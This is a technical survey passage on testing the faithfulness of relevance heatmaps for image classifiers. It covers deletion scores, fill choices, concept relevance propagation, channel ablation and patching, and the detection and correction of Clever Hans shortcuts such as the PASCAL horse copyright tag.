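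### The same map for "cube" and "sphere"

Arras and colleagues saw their results as a challenge to earlier tests. Guided backpropagation did well in their evaluation, although it had failed the randomization test and done badly on ROAR. They also doubted that rank-1 convergence, which makes z-plus maps stop depending on the class, mattered in their 12-layer network.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) reran the experiment to check this in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They trained the same kind of network to 93.47% accuracy on the full set of questions, close to the original's 93.3%. Then they made three z-plus maps for each of 1,000 examples: one for the right answer, one for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" in place of "cube", and one for a different question about the same scene.

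The map moved to other objects when the question changed, but it did not visibly change when the explanation was for the wrong answer.

The network's design explains how both can happen. It divides the scene into an 8 × 8 grid, forms all 4,096 pairs of cells, and attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair. Cells that match the question produce stronger activations in the layers that follow. Relevance follows those activations back to the right object, whichever answer it started from.

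If someone retrained only the network's final layers for a new task, the map would stay the same, so it couldn't explain the new behaviour. CLEVR-XAI scores only the map for the network's own answer, so it missed this problem. Adding a map for a wrong answer to each question would have exposed it.

A planted answer can also be part of an object. Arras and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark of synthetic flowers in which the class depends on the colour of one part, mainly the petals or the stem. The score is the overlap between the heatmap and that part. This addresses a weakness of composite LRP maps, which can show which animal counted towards a class but not which part of it. The flowers are an easy case, though, because every picture contains a single flower of the same size.

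### When the network is at fault

A heatmap that misses the object may still be accurate, as with the tench that a network recognized by the fingers holding it. If a network relied on a marker in the corner of a medical scan, the map should highlight that corner, not the tumour a doctor outlined.

The network may also have learned too little. Samek and colleagues note that a random classifier gives random heatmaps. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the heatmaps' AOPC rose with the network's accuracy during training. In CLEVR-XAI, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.90 for answers the network was almost certain of, compared with 0.85 overall. The method was the same, so the difference came from the network or the difficulty of the questions.

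Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, used AOPC to score Grad-CAM maps from a detector of faked video. In federated training, several organizations train one network without sharing their data. They simulated five such organizations. When the five had fairly similar data, the maps scored at least as well as those from ordinary training. When the data differed greatly, the maps became incoherent and on average highlighted the wrong places. Grad-CAM's formula was the same throughout, so a low score there reflects the detector as much as the method.

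Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered the object and then the background, which can help show whether a heatmap that misses the object is wrong or the network relied on something else. If the network makes the same prediction with the object covered, the heatmap may well be accurate.

### Fill values and training stages in 2026

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of fill matters. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches by filling them with black, white or the lowest value in the scan, or by attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch without painting over it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is a method made for transformers.

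| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The fill changes which method comes first, but the top two are so close that their order means little. It has a bigger effect on how the methods compare with random removal. With black patches, all the methods do about as well as chance, and HiResCAM does slightly worse, so a researcher who had tried only black might have concluded that none of the heatmaps worked. All of them clearly beat chance with attention masking. Black was far outside the range of values in the scans, so the black patches probably disrupted the prediction wherever they fell.

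Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the soundest choice, but convolutional networks have no attention to mask. Their results for HiResCAM don't contradict the proof of its faithfulness, because that proof covers a convolutional layer followed by one fully connected layer. The classifier was only 57% accurate, and the study covers a single task.

The scans show why a visual check can't replace such a test. In one malignant case, every class-specific map highlighted the lesion, but the methods that produced these maps had average deletion scores ranging from 0.336 to 0.447 with attention masking.

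In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) asked whether better networks have more faithful heatmaps. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design, on each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved each trained network at ten stages of training, which gave 90 versions with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

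For Grad-CAM, they correlated the heatmap's values with the changes in the output when they removed parts of the picture, much as Selvaraju and colleagues had done with grey patches in 2016. The correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three designs. This doesn't fit easily with the rise that Samek and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, but the two studies used different measures and explanation methods.

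Göller and colleagues conclude that more complex network designs generally give more faithful explanations, increasingly so as accuracy rises. They base this on CRAFT, which groups a network's activations into recurring visual concepts. CRAFT's scores on removal and retraining tests rose with accuracy for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but not for VGG-16. The study offers no such evidence for Grad-CAM. With training, its Grad-CAM maps for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 became more concentrated but also more sensitive to slight changes in the picture, so a more concentrated map from a better network isn't necessarily more dependable.

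### What a good score supports

Deletion, insertion and ROAR use only a heatmap's ranking of the pixels. Suppose one method divides a class score of 10 among three patches as 7, 2 and 1, and another divides it as 4, 3.5 and 2.5. The contributions differ, but the patches rank in the same order, so the deletion scores are identical. A good score therefore can't confirm that relevance adds up correctly or that a particular propagation rule is right.

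Different calculations have reached the same score in practice. In the 2021 benchmark with black pixels, the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT had deletion scores that matched to three decimal places on all three sets of pictures, although DeepLIFT compares activations with a reference and the epsilon rule doesn't. CLEVR-XAI's mass accuracy depends on more than how the heatmap ranks the pixels, and the z-plus rule scored highest on it even though the rule doesn't use the layers that determined the answer.

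A good deletion score supports the claim that hiding the pixels marked by the heatmap, with the chosen fill, lowers this network's output more than hiding others. That is enough for many purposes, such as finding out whether a classifier depends on a hospital's label in the corner of a scan. The score doesn't show whether the relevance passed through the right units between the output and the pixels. Testing that requires changing the hidden channels and comparing the effect with the relevance they received.

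## Checking relevance inside the network: hidden channels and shortcuts, 2019 to 2026

Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns relevance to every neuron between the class score and the pixels, but a heatmap shows only the relevance of the pixels. A user can also stop at a hidden layer and add up the relevance over all positions in one feature map, which gives that channel's share of the score. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so these sums describe its part in a decision with 512 numbers.

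### What the numbers at a hidden layer add up to

The channels' relevances add up to the class score only after adding what the biases and the stabilizer ε absorb. A program can record both amounts. Suppose a neuron adds the activations of channel A (4) and channel B (2) to a bias of −4. The result, 2, passes through a ReLU and becomes the class score.

| Rule | Channel A | Channel B | Bias | Stabilizer | Total |
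|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | −2.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Z-plus | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every row adds up to the score. But under LRP-0, the two channels alone add up to 6, three times the score, even though nothing has gone wrong.

The total can't show which row has the right shares. Setting either channel to zero switches the neuron off and lowers the score by 2, yet all three rules give A twice as much relevance as B. No rule that conserves relevance could match both drops, because they add up to 4 and the score is only 2. A mismatch with an intervention therefore doesn't always mean that a rule is faulty, but it does mean that a channel's relevance isn't the amount the score would drop if that channel were removed.

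The comparison is fairer when only a weighted sum lies above the layer. In the earlier two-input network, the output was h₁ − h₂ = 3 − 1 = 2. Removing h₁ lowers the output by 3, and removing h₂ raises it by 1. LRP-0 assigns relevances of 3 and −1, which match these effects. The z-plus rule assigns 2 and 0, which also sum to the output but don't match the effects of removal.

### Following one channel to the pixels

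An ordinary heatmap adds together the relevance that arrives through every channel. If it highlights a bird's head, it doesn't show whether the network used the colour of the head, the shape of the eye or both. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate these contributions by letting relevance through only one channel, or a chosen few:

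1. Run the image through the network and start with the score of one class, as in ordinary LRP.
2. Pass relevance down to the layer of interest.
3. Keep the relevance of the chosen channels and set all the rest in that layer to zero.
4. Continue down to the pixels with the usual rules.

In the notation used earlier for LRP, the relevance that neuron j receives from the chosen layer is

Rⱼ = Σₖ mₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ

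where mₖ is 1 if neuron k belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. A user can choose channels in several layers at once. Within a layer, relevance may pass through any of the chosen channels. Across layers, it has to pass through a chosen channel in each. If someone makes a separate map for every channel of one layer, the maps add up to the ordinary LRP map, because the rules divide each neuron's relevance in fixed proportions.

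An ordinary heatmap can mislead about how much each feature contributed, and separate maps for each channel can correct this. In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, a channel for fur contributed more to "dog" than a channel for eyes, but the eye looked more important in the ordinary heatmap. Suppose the fur has a relevance of 6 spread over 600 pixels and the eye has 3 spread over 30. Each eye pixel then gets 0.1 and each fur pixel 0.01, so the eye is ten times as bright even though it has half the relevance.

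The channels' total relevance can differ from the score, although Achtibat and colleagues describe the propagation as lossless. One of their formulas includes a bias in the denominator but assigns no relevance to it. Comparing the total with the score would show how much this matters for a particular image.

The channel maps also depend on the rules used below the chosen layer. Because the z-plus rule gradually erases differences between starting points, two channels that are active in the same place may produce nearly the same pixel pattern, even if one responds to colour and the other to shape. The maps are probably better at showing where a channel mattered than what it responded to there.

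### Example images and names

Researchers usually find out what a channel responds to by collecting the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a class. They crop each image to the receptive field of the most relevant neuron and black out the areas where the channel map is below 40% of its maximum.

The two collections can differ a lot. One VGG-16 channel was most active for brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but its top three classes by relevance were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". In the alligator picture that ranked highest by relevance, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the picture that activated it most, an ambulance, it came 27th with 0.8%. According to LRP, the strong activation apparently contributed little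 there.

Relevance can also separate channels that look redundant. In another VGG-16, several channels responded to buttons and keys and produced partly similar activation maps for the same picture. For "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. This makes sense, but the researchers didn't test it by removing the channels.

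A person still has to decide what a set of example images has in common. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a language model, GPT-4o, which names each channel and then writes an explanation of the prediction. For a picture of an American chameleon, GPT-4o wrote that the concept "lizards" contributed 40.62%. The five percentages in its text add up to exactly 100, so they are shares of the combined relevance of the top five channels, not the whole layer's. In a cat picture that Achtibat and colleagues explain, the most relevant channel had only 5.8% of the layer's relevance.

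The language model can also make an odd result sound reasonable. For a cheeseburger, it had named the third most relevant channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns". The highlighted area contained French fries, so the model wrote that fries look like sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. That may be true, but the model had been instructed to look for this kind of association. Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate such texts for quality and helpfulness, but neither rating measures whether the network used the fries.

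### Removing channels in order of relevance

Achtibat and colleagues tested channel rankings much as earlier researchers had tested pixel rankings. For 250 ImageNet pictures that VGG-16 classified with a probability above 50%, they ranked the 512 channels of the network's last convolutional layer by relevance and set the channels to zero one after another.

| | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
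| Channels needed to account for this share of the relevance | 58 | 74 | 100 |
| Channels removed before confidence fell by this much | 14 | 16 | 20 |

When they started with the channels ranked least relevant, confidence didn't fall by 85% until they had removed 508 of the 512. The ranking therefore contains information about which channels the network's confidence depends on.

Confidence fell by more than the removed channels' share of the relevance. Removing the top 14 channels destroyed 85% of the confidence, but it took 58 channels to account for 85% of the relevance. If confidence means the softmax probability, part of the gap comes from the softmax. With a class score of 10 and the only other class at 7, the probability is 0.95. Losing 60% of the score leaves 4 against 7 and a probability of 0.05, a fall of 95%. The rest of the gap could come from channels that the network needs jointly,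 like A and B in the example above.

The comparison was also easy to pass, since the ranking was compared only with its reverse. Ranking the channels by activation times gradient would have shown whether LRP's special rules helped.

In residual networks, relevance can bypass a layer through the skip connection, so a channel can be the most relevant in its layer and still have little effect on the output. An analysis therefore also has to account for how much relevance passes through each layer. In a ResNet-34, one layer received about 52% of the total relevance on average and another about 0.6%. Removing channels from the first had a strong effect, but when the researchers removed every channel from the second, average confidence stayed above 80% of its starting value.

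Yeom and others (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, made networks smaller by adding up each channel's relevance over a set of reference images and deleting the channels with the least. Their method did at least as well as established criteria when they retrained the network after each round of deletions, and clearly better when data was scarce and they didn't retrain. The result without retraining is the more useful check, because retraining can repair the damage from deleting the wrong channels. Successful pruning shows that channels with little relevance are often dispensable, but it doesn't show that LRP divides the score correctly among the rest.

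### Swapping activations

Setting a channel to zero can put the network in a state that no real image would produce. Researchers who study language models often use activation patching instead. They run the model on two similar prompts, replace one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measure how the output changes. Because this is slow for large models, they often estimate the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient.

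In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP, the component's relevance divided by its activation. They tested this relevance patching on eight language models with 100 pairs of sentences in which two names swap roles. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains were smaller for attention layers. This is strong evidence that LRP's rules can improve on the gradient inside a network. However, these rules were designed for transformers, so the result doesn't show that the z-plus rule is reliable in an image classifier.

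*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used relevance patching to find about 200 neurons that accounted for almost all of a model's behaviour on a test task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) treats the method as a "hypothesis generator" and then intervenes on the neurons it finds. The intervention matters because a component can contribute a lot to a sum without being important to the result. In *reward-lens* (2026), which studies models that score chatbot answers and doesn't use LRP, the three largest contributions to one score came from the last three layers, but the three components whose replacement changed the score most were in the first two.

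### The horse and the copyright tag

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Researchers use the name for a classifier that gets the right answers from a cue that happens to appear with them.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe the best-known case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, they compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarizes small local patterns and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models did about equally well on horses, with average precisions of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model. Over all 20 classes the older model was much worse, at 60% compared with 72%, so horses looked like one of its successes.

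The network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. The older model no longer recognized a horse when they removed the tag from its picture, and it classified a sports car on a meadow as a horse when they pasted the tag onto that picture. Removing the tag left the convolutional network's output virtually unchanged. These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps alone because they change only the suspected cause.

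Looking at maps one by one takes too long for a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and splits the collection where the links are weakest.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, numbers from the clustering calculation that indicate how many well-separated groups there are.
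5. Have a person inspect the groups.

For horses, the analysis found four groups of maps. One highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones, because the tag's position in the map depends on the picture's shape. Clustering of this kind works well for a cue that stays in one place, but a misleading colour or texture that can appear anywhere should be harder to find.

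The method also found a shortcut in the convolutional network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program had padded the others by repeating their edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures this produced strips of plain blue, which the network used to recognize aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

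### When a highlighted shortcut isn't decisive

A shortcut that stands out on a heatmap may not determine the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues used LRP to explain how a network classified an ImageNet picture of a safe, and the heatmap highlighted a band across the middle that contained a faint watermark. They found the 20 channels with the most relevance in that area and set them to zero one by one. The network became less confident but still recognized the safe, so it must have had other evidence.

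They then looked for other classes in which one of these channels was highly relevant. The channel also responded to watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. But the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it to remove the shortcut would harm some legitimate predictions.

In a skin-lesion classifier, the same approach identified channels that responded to colourful sticking plasters. Achtibat and colleagues copied the plaster's activations from one picture into the hidden layer for 160 pictures without plasters. On average, the score for a benign mole rose, and in some cases the prediction changed. In 25 other pictures that contained plasters, replacing the plaster's activations with those of bare skin lowered that score. The experiment confirmed that the classifier treated plasters as evidence of a benign mole.

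### Can people find a shortcut from the maps?

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether non-experts could use such explanations. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on pictures with black borders, which appeared only with certain classes for one network and with all classes for the other. Cropping the border lowered the first network's class score by 31.2% on average and the second's by 0.3%. For each explanation method, 25 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then judged from 14 explanations whether the border had affected the prediction.

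| Explanation | Correct answers | Workers' confidence | Rated clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

SHAP estimates Shapley values for patches of the image. Workers with ordinary LRP maps did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, even though the researchers had told them exactly what to look for. Workers with integrated gradients were the most confident and the least accurate.

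The workers who saw channel-based explanations did much better, but they were also the only group given a written label for each channel. An automatic captioning program suggested the labels, and the researchers edited them where necessary. A label that mentions a border would answer much of the question. These workers still blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no effect.

In practice, people rarely know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo and others tested this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by training networks to rely on artifacts they had planted. They found the explanation methods ineffective when the user didn't know about the artifact in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heatmaps also suggested that a network relied on an artifact when it didn't. In an earlier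 study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), people failed to identify faulty networks from heatmaps and relied mainly on the predicted labels.

These results are consistent with the horse case. The copyright tag was visible, stayed in one corner and had nothing to do with horses, so a bright spot there was obviously odd. The aeroplane padding was harder to notice, and even specialists overlooked it until clustering grouped the maps.

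### Correcting the shortcut

The simplest correction is to change the data, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with their pictures of doctors and nurses. Hägele and colleagues used LRP maps to find three kinds of bias in tumour images: a labelling bias throughout the dataset, a small artificial mark that appeared with only one class, and a type of tissue missing from the training set. Reducing the labelling bias tended to improve the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, by about 5%.

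Collecting better data isn't always possible, so researchers have developed ways to correct a network with the data they have. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five:

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | Trains the network to do well on the group of images it handles worst |
| DFR | Retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal groups |
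| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the activations of a hidden layer |
| RR-ClArC | Penalizes the network in training for being sensitive to that direction |
| CFKD | Adds altered copies of images from which the shortcut's link to the class has gone |

The direction in P-ClArC and RR-ClArC is a combination of channels that changes when the shortcut is present. If a hidden layer's activations are (3, 4) and the shortcut affects only the second channel, removing the shortcut's direction leaves (3, 0). This also removes any legitimate information in that channel, as with the channel that responded to both watermarks and whiskers.

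Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard by using few images and a shortcut that almost always accompanied the class in both the training and validation data. Suppose a validation set has 49 horses with a tag, 49 other animals without one, one horse without a tag and one other animal with one. A network that uses only the tag gets 98% right. Only the two exceptions reveal the fault, so the choice between two corrected networks may depend on a single image.

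They found that the three explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and that CFKD improved results most consistently. Bender also co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so this isn't a fully independent test of it. Every method except CFKD requires information about which images contain the shortcut, so the researchers tested those methods twice, once with the true groups and once with groups from SpRAy. SpRAy worked less well when the features were complex or one group was very small. They also found that the validation set contained too few exceptions to be a reliable basis for choosing a model or its settings.

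The success of the explanation-based methods is weak evidence for heatmaps, because CFKD works with altered images and the two ClArC methods work with directions in the activations. Relevance maps were used to find the groups, and this step was one of the main obstacles.

### Statistical tests on channel relevances

With hundreds of channels in a layer, some will look important by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, a method for limiting such false findings. The paper applies it to a convolutional network that predicts how accessible stretches of DNA are in different cell types of a zebrafish embryo. People can often recognize what a channel responds to in a photograph, but a highlighted stretch of DNA needs further analysis, so it helps to know which channels are worth analyzing.

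CUTTIE computes each channel's relevance for each cell type using concept relevance propagation. It uses one set of DNA sequences to arrange the channels in a tree, placing channels whose relevances rise and fall together in the same branch. It uses a separate set to test whether a branch's relevances carry information about the measured accessibility beyond what the rest of the layer provides. It tests the whole layer first and moves down to smaller branches only where the test succeeds.

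For a branch with |C| of the layer's M channels, the p-value p has to satisfy

p × M / |C| ≤ α

where α is the accepted probability of making even one false finding anywhere in the tree. With 200 channels and α = 0.05, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a branch of 20 channels needs 0.005, and a single channel needs 0.00025. Testing branches also helps with duplicates. If two channels carry the same information, neither adds anything to the other, but the pair can still pass together.

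In a simulation with known answers, the procedure found the branches whose concepts affected the target. In the zebrafish network, the selected channels corresponded to known motifs, short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins bind to. Earlier research had found these motifs active in the same cell types.

The test compares relevance with the measured accessibility, so a branch can pass because its relevance is correlated with the right answer, even if LRP has divided the score badly. Removing the selected channels and measuring the change in the network's predictions would instead test their importance directly. The error limit depends on valid p-values, which require the regressions behind each test to be accurate enough.
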